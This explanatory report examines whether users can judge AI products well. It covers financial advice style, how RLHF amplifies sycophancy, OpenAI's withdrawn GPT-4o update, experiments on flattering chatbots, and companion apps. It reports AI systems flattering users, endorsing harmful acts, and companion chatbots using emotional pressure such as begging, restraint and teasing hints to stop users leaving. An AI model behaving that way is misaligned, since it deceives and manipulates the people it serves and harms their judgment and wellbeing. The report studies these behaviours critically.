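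People rated the planner's style clearer, better reasoned and less likely to cause financial harm than the AI's, even though the recommendation and the main reasons for it were the same. When they saw all three versions side by side, 47 per cent ranked the planner's style first, 29 per cent the forum's and 24 per cent the AI's. People preferred the planner's style just as strongly when the versions had no labels. Only 7 per cent said the stated source had influenced their ranking, while 66 per cent mentioned clear reasoning.

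An AI company could therefore make its product's advice seem better by changing only how it is written. ChatGPT can write like a financial planner without having a planner's training or anyone to check its work. Kapadia and colleagues cite research that found AI's financial recommendations mostly follow accepted principles but are less reliable on subtler points that depend on a household's circumstances. Users are also least likely to spot mistakes on those points.

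The experiment doesn't show whether people can recognize bad advice, because all the recommendations were meant to be sound. Participants did worry more about harm when the stakes were high, and less when an established financial principle could settle the question. Clear writing is also valuable, since people may be more likely to follow good advice that they understand.

### What helps users learn

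Users learn fastest when a bad result appears quickly and has an obvious cause. A programmer whose code crashes knows at once that something is wrong, and after a few weeks she may know which tasks her AI assistant handles badly. If she never finds out how its answers turned out, repeated use may just make her more comfortable with it.

Comparing two assistants side by side is quick but can mislead. The people who ranked financial advice saw all three versions together and mostly noticed style.

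Small differences in benefit are even harder to see. A programmer could copy METR's method by tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, and then timing herself, but she would learn very little unless the effect was very large. METR's programmers did only about 15 tasks each on average, and even their combined results were barely enough to establish whether AI slowed them down.

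Independent tests can find what individual users miss, such as differences in guessing rates, because testers ask many questions to which they already know the answers. User reviews are a weaker guide, since they come from people who chose a product and often from those who stayed with it. Research that compares people by how much they use a product has the same weakness. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI math tutor, in which middle-school students who used it regularly did better on a year-end test than similar students who used it less. The regular users may have been more motivated, and a parent who heard about their scores couldn't tell whether the tutor had helped.

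It is unclear how many ordinary users look at independent tests before choosing an assistant, but probably few do, since hardly any printer owners knew the cost of printing when they bought their printers. Even a user who looks up a test may look only at the overall ranking, which can place a model near the top despite a high guessing rate. The score may also be for a model or setting that she doesn't get. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and a free assistant may use less.

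Tests can still help people who never read them, if reviewers and employers avoid models that guess too often and companies respond. But in November 2026, the leading companies' models still differed in how often they guessed, even though the rates had been published.

### Which uses give clear feedback

Everyday uses differ in how soon and how clearly a bad result shows.

| Use | When a bad result shows | How clear it is |
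|---|---|---|
| Writing a spreadsheet formula | Within minutes | Clear if the formula fails, but a plausible wrong number may go unnoticed |
| Finding a shop's opening hours | Usually the same day | Very clear |
| Drafting an email | At once for tone, within days for the reader's reaction | Fairly clear |
| Saving time at work | Possibly never | Unclear without timed comparisons |
| Studying | At the next exam without AI | The grade is clear, but not what it would have been otherwise |
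| Satisfying curiosity about a fact | Often never | Unclear unless something contradicts the answer |
| Treating a minor illness | Within days or weeks | Unclear, because most minor illnesses pass anyway |
| Choosing long-term investments | After years or decades | Unclear, because luck also affects returns |

People often use AI for tasks where it is hard to judge whether it helped. According to figures that Contractor and Reyes cite, college-age users send nearly half of all ChatGPT messages, and more than a quarter of those relate to learning. Kapadia and colleagues cite a survey of 4,000 American consumers in which 51 per cent had used AI for financial advice or information.

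Companies could help users notice some bad results sooner. A study assistant could end each session with a short quiz that students take without its help, and mark their answers straight away. A student who hadn't learned the material would find out before the exam, though she might blame the assistant and switch to one that didn't test her.

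## Whether users prefer AI that flatters them

A user may know which assistant is better for her and still prefer a worse one. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in sycophancy. Critics fear that people like AI that flatters them, that companies will therefore make their products more and more flattering, and that users will be worse off. Each claim could be true without the others. People might enjoy some flattery without wanting more than they already get, or enjoy it without being harmed.

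### How training on approval produces flattery

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then usually trains it on people's judgments of its answers. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to score answers the way those people would. The developer then trains the language model to give higher-scoring answers.

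If the people comparing answers prefer those that agree with the user, those answers will get higher scores. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found this tendency in Anthropic's comparison data in 2024.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user states a false belief. Before this training, the model agrees with her 30 per cent of the time and corrects her 70 per cent of the time. People who compare the two kinds of answer prefer the agreeable one 60 per cent of the time. In the standard statistical model of such comparisons, the scores then differ by

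score for agreeing − score for correcting = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e<sup>β × score</sup> and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores. The odds that the model agrees with her become

(0.3 / 0.7) × 1.5<sup>β</sup>

| β | How often the model agrees with the false belief |
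|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

People preferred agreement in 60 per cent of comparisons, but the trained model agrees far more often than that, because training pushes it toward whichever answer scores higher, even if the difference is small. A company can get a similar result without this training by having the model write four answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. If each answer has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing with the user, at least one of the four will agree in 76 per cent of cases (1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>).

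Training makes the model agree more often only if people prefer agreement. If people were evenly split between the two answers, the model would still agree 30 per cent of the time at any β. Agreement also stays low if the model strongly favours the correct answer to begin with. If it agreed with the false belief 1 per cent of the time before training, it would agree about 7 per cent of the time at a β of 5.

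In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that agreeable answers often scored higher, which shifted the model's behavior in every setup they tried. They also derived a penalty for agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. A company can therefore learn from people's ratings without making its model more sycophantic, though the model's ratings may be slightly lower.

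### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

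OpenAI had first given the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those who had the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that the update did well in the test because users came back more often. It also reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the new version was too sycophantic, but OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

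OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

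A new version of an AI can test well and still provoke a public backlash. If 90 of every 100 users like it slightly better and 10 can't stand it, average ratings may still rise. People may also enjoy flattery in a single answer but become irritated once they notice the pattern.

Complaints led OpenAI to reverse the update quickly, before many monthly subscriptions could have run out. But this flattery was extreme enough for people to notice and mock, and milder flattery might have survived. According to The Decoder, the version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy.

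Users also disagree about whether they want the flattery gone. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online posts about it. Some users complained that ChatGPT never challenged them, or that it gave in to their corrections even when they were wrong, while others valued the validation.

### The protests over GPT-4o's retirement

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o. Users protested, and within days the company restored the older model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, explaining that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this was about 100,000 people. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, according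 to *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026).

The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because most ChatGPT users don't pay and so couldn't choose it. But the protests are weak evidence that people wanted more flattery. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier, so the protesters were defending a different version. Paying customers told the company that they liked GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style and needed time to move creative work to another model. Some had also become attached to it.

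Warmth and agreement are different, since a friend can be kind while telling you that you are wrong. If people mainly want warmth, a company could provide it without endorsing their mistakes. OpenAI already lets users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

### Whether people like being agreed with

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used controlled experiments to separate agreement from warmth in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, the *Science* study that Tappin discussed. They first tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's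 signature.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in one of four disputes adapted from the forum, and read a reply that either supported what that person had done or said it was wrong. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot about a real conflict of their own, and the chatbot either took their side or disapproved of what they had done.

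Participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the supportive AI more and were more inclined to consult it again, by about 13 per cent in the live chats. One of the experiments with imagined disputes used replies in both a warm, human style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style made little difference to the ratings, so people were responding mainly to the agreement.

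In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested which style of AI people choose after trying the alternatives. They asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem with three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o, for three turns each. One agreed with the user, one was neutral and one challenged the user's reasoning.

When the researchers asked which version they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the agreeable one. If people had chosen at random, a third would have picked it. People who chose it were more likely than others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. The other 45.4 per cent preferred one of the less agreeable versions, so a company that offered only the most popular style would not be offering them their first choice.

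Both experiments used versions that researchers had designed to agree or disagree. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) also tested a version with no added instructions about how to treat the user's views. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with either this version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini or one of three others. One of the three had instructions to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The other two had instructions to be mildly or strongly agreeable.

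In a separate test, the researchers measured how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly challenged it.

| Version | Right answers under pressure | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81.9% | Less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy than the ordinary version |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | Used for comparison |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | No clear difference from the ordinary version |
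| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | No clear difference from the ordinary version |

On scales from 1 to 5, the independent version scored lower than the ordinary one by about 0.8 points for respect, 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.5 for trust. This doesn't show that people knowingly gave up accuracy, because the policy questions had no agreed answers. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, so people may have disliked how it disagreed. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that agreement matters even when the tone is the same, though they tested this on personal disputes rather than policy questions.

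Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. When asked in general terms, people may therefore prefer a more honest assistant than the one they rate highest after a conversation.

Some people may also mistake agreement for honesty. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the supportive AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". An agreeable assistant suits a user who wants comfort, but a user who chooses it for an impartial opinion has misjudged it. The problem is therefore partly that users prefer agreeable assistants and partly that some may not be able to tell when an assistant isn't impartial.

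### Whether users want more and more of it

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether people want more flattery than current assistants provide. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. Before each decision, they stated which way they were leaning. They then decided without AI, after talking with an ordinary chatbot for up to four minutes, or after talking with a more sycophantic one that had instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning.

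The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the arguments it raised supported the person's leaning. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the share was 77 per cent. People rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on a five-point scale. On average, about 65 per cent of people wanted the same chatbot again. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic chatbot, though that difference could be due to chance.

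These differences are too small to show that people dislike extra flattery, but they are evidence against a growing preference for it. The same participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again when it ran on GPT-5.2 than when it ran on the older GPT-4o, so they did respond to other improvements. Naveed and Fain likewise found that making an assistant more agreeable than usual didn't improve its ratings.

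Companies don't appear to be steadily making their models more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including models behind leading chat products in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment. One-sidedness showed no clear trend among models released since 2024.

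This comparison used only each model's first reply, so it can't show what happens late in a long conversation or after an assistant has learned about its user. OpenAI has seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse. The comparison was also about economic decisions, and a model might flatter users more about their marriage or poetry.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already provide about as much validation as users like best. If so, competition would discourage companies from either adding flattery or removing it. A company that made its assistant more independent might lose users, as the low ratings for Naveed and Fain's independent version suggest. And if all the rival assistants have the same bias, competition can't cancel it out.

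### Whether flattery harms users

The evidence that flattery harms users is strongest for personal disputes. In Cheng and colleagues' two experiments with imagined disputes, people who read supportive replies felt more in the right than people who read critical ones, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 1.03 points. In the live chats about real conflicts, the differences were smaller, at 1.04 points for feeling in the right and 0.49 for willingness to repair the relationship.

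When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received supportive ones. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence on their judgment.

In the imagined disputes, the forum's members had judged the person to be at fault, so a participant who felt more in the right was probably mistaken. Nobody had established who was at fault in the live chats, and the chatbot had only one side's account, so the critical version may have persuaded some blameless people to apologize. These experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later reconciled.

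A longer experiment found smaller harms. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot were supposed to have 12 conversations with it. The researchers chose topics on which agreeing with the user could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People felt more understood by the agreeable chatbot than by the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. But by the end they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They had also become nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. They didn't spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was about the same. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the finding needs repeating.

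In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking with a sycophantic chatbot seems to have helped. Without AI, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of 249 experts, 82 per cent had predicted that the gap would widen, as it would have if flattery had led people to take their leanings further.

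Moving closer together isn't always an improvement, since two people who want to give different amounts to a stranger may each be right about their own preferences. But on questions with a correct answer, the chatbot also improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. They seem to have learned from the facts and opposing arguments it raised, even though it raised more arguments on their side.

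Extra flattery removed most of this benefit. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap narrowed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. These users ended up about where they would have been without AI.

Conlon and Schwardmann explain both results by suggesting that people allow for the flattery they expect. A student who knows her assistant adds two points to every mark out of ten will read an 8 as a 6. If the assistant starts adding three points without her noticing, she will read a 9 as a 7 and overrate her work. This explanation fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users. But a student can't correct for an assistant that gives every essay a 10, because its marks don't distinguish good essays from bad ones.

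Flattery made no clear difference to the quality of simple emails in a study by Naveed and Fain. They had 198 people write two emails, one to a shop about the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbors, and revise them using an assistant's feedback. Drafts improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and final quality was similar for all four versions of the assistant. People who used the independent version added the most words on average. The emails may have been too easy for better criticism to matter.

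### Why the studies reach different results

The experiments compared agreeable AI with different alternatives, and they covered different subjects.

| Study | Agreeable AI compared with | Subject | Length of use | Main effect of agreeable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Critical AI | Personal disputes | One reply or one chat | People felt more in the right and less willing to make up |
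| Ibrahim and colleagues | Mainly neutral AI | Personal advice | Three weeks | Slightly lower satisfaction with social life |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No AI | Mostly economic decisions | A few minutes per decision | People moved away from their initial leanings |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary and independent AI | Policy questions and emails | A few short chats | No clear difference in how often opinions changed or how well people wrote |

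Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the flattering chatbot is compared with. Suppose a person's willingness to apologize is 4.5 points without AI, 4.4 after talking to an agreeable chatbot and 4.9 after talking to a critical one. The two chatbots differ by 0.5 points, about as much as in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, but only 0.1 of that comes from flattery. The other 0.4 comes from the critical chatbot making the person more willing to apologize.

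Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues compared agreeable and neutral chatbots in a further experiment, in which 1,099 people discussed conflicts. After one conversation, the agreeable chatbot hadn't made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This result suggests that criticism caused part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found, although the two studies measured different outcomes.

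Comparing flattering AI with critical AI still shows what users might gain from a more candid assistant. But it can't show whether flattery leaves users worse off than they would otherwise have been, which is the comparison Tappin recommends.

The subject of the conversation matters too. Someone deciding how to invest has little reason to feel insulted by an opposing argument, and the assistant can supply facts she lacks. But a user describing a quarrel may want to hear that she is a good person, and the assistant has only her account of it. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral decisions and others, but the moral decisions they studied were about things like sharing money or supporting a policy. They accept that flattery may do more harm when people's identities are at stake.

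The studies also used different amounts of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot still devoted 38 per cent of its arguments to the other side. In Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes, the supportive reply endorsed what the person had done, which gave them less reason to reconsider. Two assistants that researchers call sycophantic may therefore affect users differently.

Finally, a few minutes with a chatbot can't reveal effects that take time. During Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people felt increasingly understood by the agreeable chatbot, although it remembered nothing between conversations. The feeling might keep growing over a year, especially with an assistant that has a memory, or people might tire of constant agreement.

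### What a longer experiment would need to measure

None of these studies shows what people choose after using an honest assistant for months. An experiment could randomly assign people to no assistant or to one of three versions of the same assistant: one that agrees with users less than today's products do, one that agrees about as much, and one that agrees more. It should vary warmth separately from agreement, so that people don't reject honest advice just because it sounds cold.

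Participants would choose a version on the first day, after several months, and again after seeing how their own decisions had turned out. They would have to receive the version they chose, since a hypothetical choice would have no consequences for them. If many people who first wanted the agreeable version later switched to the honest one, their early choices would be a poor guide to what they prefer on reflection. If they kept the agreeable version even after seeing the results, it would be harder to justify calling it bad for them.

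The researchers would also need evidence that doesn't depend on the user's opinion. They could ask the other person in a quarrel whether it was resolved, or have experts assess financial decisions without knowing which assistant the user had. They should keep following people who stop using their assistant, because those people may have been harmed or found something better.

Such an experiment would have to be large, because the effects may be small. Researchers need about 400 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,600 per group for a difference of 0.1. Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 per group. An AI company could recruit enough people more easily than a university could, since it already compares versions of its product by giving them to different users.

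The company would learn the most by recording when users change their minds. If users come to prefer an honest assistant only after two months, but most who dislike it leave in the first week, the company will lose them before they find out that it helps.

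## AI companions and users who are young, lonely or unwell

The experiments on flattery recruited adults, most of whom could presumably stop using a chatbot they disliked. Many people who talk to AI for company are in a weaker position. A twelve-year-old has little experience of friendship to compare a chatbot with. A lonely adult may see that an AI companion takes up her evenings but have nobody else to spend them with. Someone in a mental health crisis may be unable to judge whether a chatbot is making it worse. User choice is most likely to fail these people, and the choices of more careful users can't protect them if the harm depends on the user's state of mind at the time.

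### How companions work and earn money

A companion is usually a language model instructed to play a character with a name, personality and way of talking. The user picks a character or writes one, and the app may store details from earlier conversations so that the character can refer to them. Character.AI, one of the largest services, offers fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and therapists, many of them written by other users. People can become very attached to their companions. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that some users of the companion app Replika described reactions like grief when it removed erotic role play.

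AI companion companies earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which tend to bring in more when people use the app for longer. Sessions can last as long as those on gaming platforms, but many users eventually leave, which gives companies a reason to earn as much as they can from each user before then.

*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) found that romantic and sexual sites received 44 per cent of British visits to companion websites, compared with 30 per cent worldwide. It also found that most platforms lacked adequate age safeguards. Visitors to romantic and sexual sites spent less time there and returned less often than visitors to sites that mix romance with coaching and personal support. The study suggests that the products may not yet be good enough to meet demand, in which case use would rise as they improve.

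### How many people use AI for company

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports that 81 per cent of the children who were online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those, 53 per cent had used one for schoolwork and 9 per cent for company or to have someone to talk to. About a third of the children who used chatbots did so daily, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*.

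*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a higher figure for an older group. In a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. About 93 per cent of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most young people who use AI for company also have friends.

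Estimates vary partly because survey questions differ. Ofcom asked children why they used chatbots, whereas *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a US survey on whether teenagers had ever used an AI companion, and roughly three-quarters had. A child who asks a chatbot why her friend has stopped speaking to her may not think of this as companionship.

### How companions reply to a goodbye

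Many users tell a chatbot when they are about to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations. A farewell gives the app a chance to persuade the user to stay.

To find out how apps use that chance, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user in six popular companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers then read 200 replies from each app and marked those that put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The share was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose.

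In about a third of the manipulative replies, the character told the user that she was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that her leaving would hurt the character, or described the character grabbing her arm. The audit doesn't show that anyone at these companies planned such replies. Users created some of the characters, and a model trained on human writing can reproduce clingy behavior without instructions. But the companies could have tested for it, as the researchers did, and Flourish's result shows that a companion doesn't have to behave this way.

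De Freitas and colleagues then measured the effect of these replies in experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and people could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, in an imagined app and rated how likely they were to stop using it.

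| Reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages | Intent to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physically restrains the user in the story | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses her for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Tells her she is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
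| Begs her not to abandon it | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The researchers' headline figure of up to a 14-fold rise in continued engagement is for the number of messages, which started close to zero. Time in the app rose about sixfold, an increase of less than a minute and a half.

People stayed after the hint because it made them curious, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of those who kept talking, everyone asked what the chatbot wanted to say or showed interest in some other way. The other replies worked partly by making people angry, which led them to write more but not stay longer, as when someone stops to tell the chatbot off. Many people were polite even while leaving. About three-quarters of those who sent another message after a manipulative reply repeated that they were going.

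In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. People who saw it were more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than the others did.

User choice would probably remove some of the cruder replies, but it could leave the most effective kind in place. Begging and restraint make people want to leave the app, so a company that noticed this would have a reason to stop them. The hint keeps people longest and did not clearly increase their intent to leave, although they recognized it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

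All of this evidence comes from paid volunteers who chatted with an unfamiliar chatbot or imagined doing so. The experiments don't show whether such replies increase total use over months, or how they affect children and people who are already attached to a character. Losing a minute and a half matters little to someone about to make dinner, but it could matter more to a teenager who says goodnight to a chatbot several times before falling asleep.

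### Whether companions make people less lonely

Good randomized evidence, including the GPT-3 experiment that Tappin describes, shows that talking to AI can briefly relieve loneliness. De Freitas and other co-authors also found that people who talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day became less lonely over a week, and that feeling heard was an important reason. People in that research underestimated how much a companion would help, so users don't always overestimate how much these products help them.

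Longer trials have found less benefit. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Overall, the companion had no clear effect on their social health or relationships. In a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, nearly 1,000 people used different versions of ChatGPT, and those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so the heavy users may have differed from the others to begin with.

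Surveys have the same weakness. In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't, but the researchers caution that they can't tell which came first. An invented example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely and score 8 on a loneliness scale, while the other 800 score 3. Sixty per cent of the lonely people and 15 per cent of the others start using an AI companion, 120 from each group, and it lowers every user's score by one point. Users then average 4.5 and non-users about 3.5, even though the companion made every user less lonely.

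| | Lonely people | Others | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 120, each scoring 7 | 120, each scoring 2 | 4.5 |
| Non-users | 80, each scoring 8 | 680, each scoring 3 | 3.5 |

The users are one point lonelier than the non-users, even though the companion made every user less lonely. With different numbers, a harmful companion could look harmless. Surveys that follow the same people over time can give a more accurate estimate of the companion's effect, because researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start.

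### A year of companion use

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Both surveys measured how intensively people used the chatbot, whether they used it for companionship and how much they confided in it. None of these measures in the first survey had a clear direct link to well-being a year later.

The study did find small indirect links between early chatbot use and later well-being. People who used the chatbot more in the first survey tended to use it more in the second, and heavier users in the second survey had slightly lower well-being. Through these links, someone whose early use was one standard deviation above average would later have well-being 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower, about the difference between the 50th and 49th percentiles.

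Time with other people explained part of the pattern. For intensity of use, the study estimates this part by multiplying two links, one between chatbot use and time spent with others in person, and one between that time and well-being:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This fits the idea that companions displace human company, but it also fits the idea that people turn to companions after losing human company. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they couldn't tell which changed first. Someone whose friends moved away during the year might have become unhappy and then turned to Character.AI. The study accounted for people's well-being at the start, but not for what happened to them between the surveys.

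Another problem is that 63 per cent of participants dropped out. Most of them were no longer active on the website where the researchers had recruited them. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but no adjustment can fully make up for the missing responses.

The study shows that people's use of a product can change after they choose it. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number whose descriptions of the relationship suggested companionship rose from 173 to 217. Someone who downloads an app to play with fictional characters may not expect to be confiding in one a year later, much as payday borrowers may not expect to borrow again. About a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI. The heaviest early users were the least likely to have stopped, even though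 they would have the most to gain from leaving if companions do harm heavy users.

### How a high average hides rare harm

A product whose average effect is close to zero can still harm some users. For example, a hypothetical companion app might have 100,000 users, each of whom gains or loses some units of well-being over a year and rates the app from 1 to 5.

| Group | Users | Effect on each user | Total effect | Rating |
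|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better off | 90,000 | +2 | +180,000 | 5 |
| No difference | 9,900 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gravely harmed | 100 | −500 | −50,000 | 1 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | +1.3 on average | +130,000 | 4.798 on average |

A companion app with 100,000 users could be good on average, and good for nearly every user, but still leave one in a thousand worse off. For those hundred people, the harm might be a suicide attempt or a psychotic episode, which a refund can't undo.

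The company would hardly see this harm in its ratings. If it made the app harmless and the hundred users rated it 3 instead of 1, the average would rise from 4.798 to 4.800. To detect this difference reliably, the company would need about 1.4 million users in each of two test groups, far more than it has. Real ratings could reflect even less of the harm, because some people in crisis value the companion highly and others stop answering surveys.

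The company wouldn't notice the harm in its revenue either. If every user pays $10 a month, the hundred harmed users bring in $1,000 of the company's $1 million, so it would lose only 0.1% of its revenue if they all left. The other users have no reason to leave, since the app does them no harm.

Competition may also discourage companies from fixing this. Suppose a safeguard interrupts some conversations with the number of a crisis line. It prevents half of the grave harm but annoys the 99,900 other users, who each lose 0.1 units. Those users lose 9,990 units in total, while the safeguard prevents 25,000 units of harm, so users as a whole are better off. But nearly everyone is annoyed and only fifty people benefit, so a rival without the safeguard might win customers.

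A company can find rare harm by looking for it directly, for instance by counting conversations that show signs of a crisis and having clinicians read a sample. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users then, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, because many people talk to a chatbot when they are already in distress.

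AI companions may make some of these users safer. When Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, 3 per cent reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the app. De Freitas and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a small share of companion users disclosed a mental health crisis to their chatbots, which often gave inadequate or potentially harmful replies.

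### Lawsuits over deaths

A lawsuit can make a company take account of harm that barely affects its ratings or revenue. If ten of the hundred people in the example, or their families, each won $1 million, the company would owe $10 million of its $12 million yearly revenue. It would then have a strong reason to protect users whose subscriptions are worth almost nothing to it.

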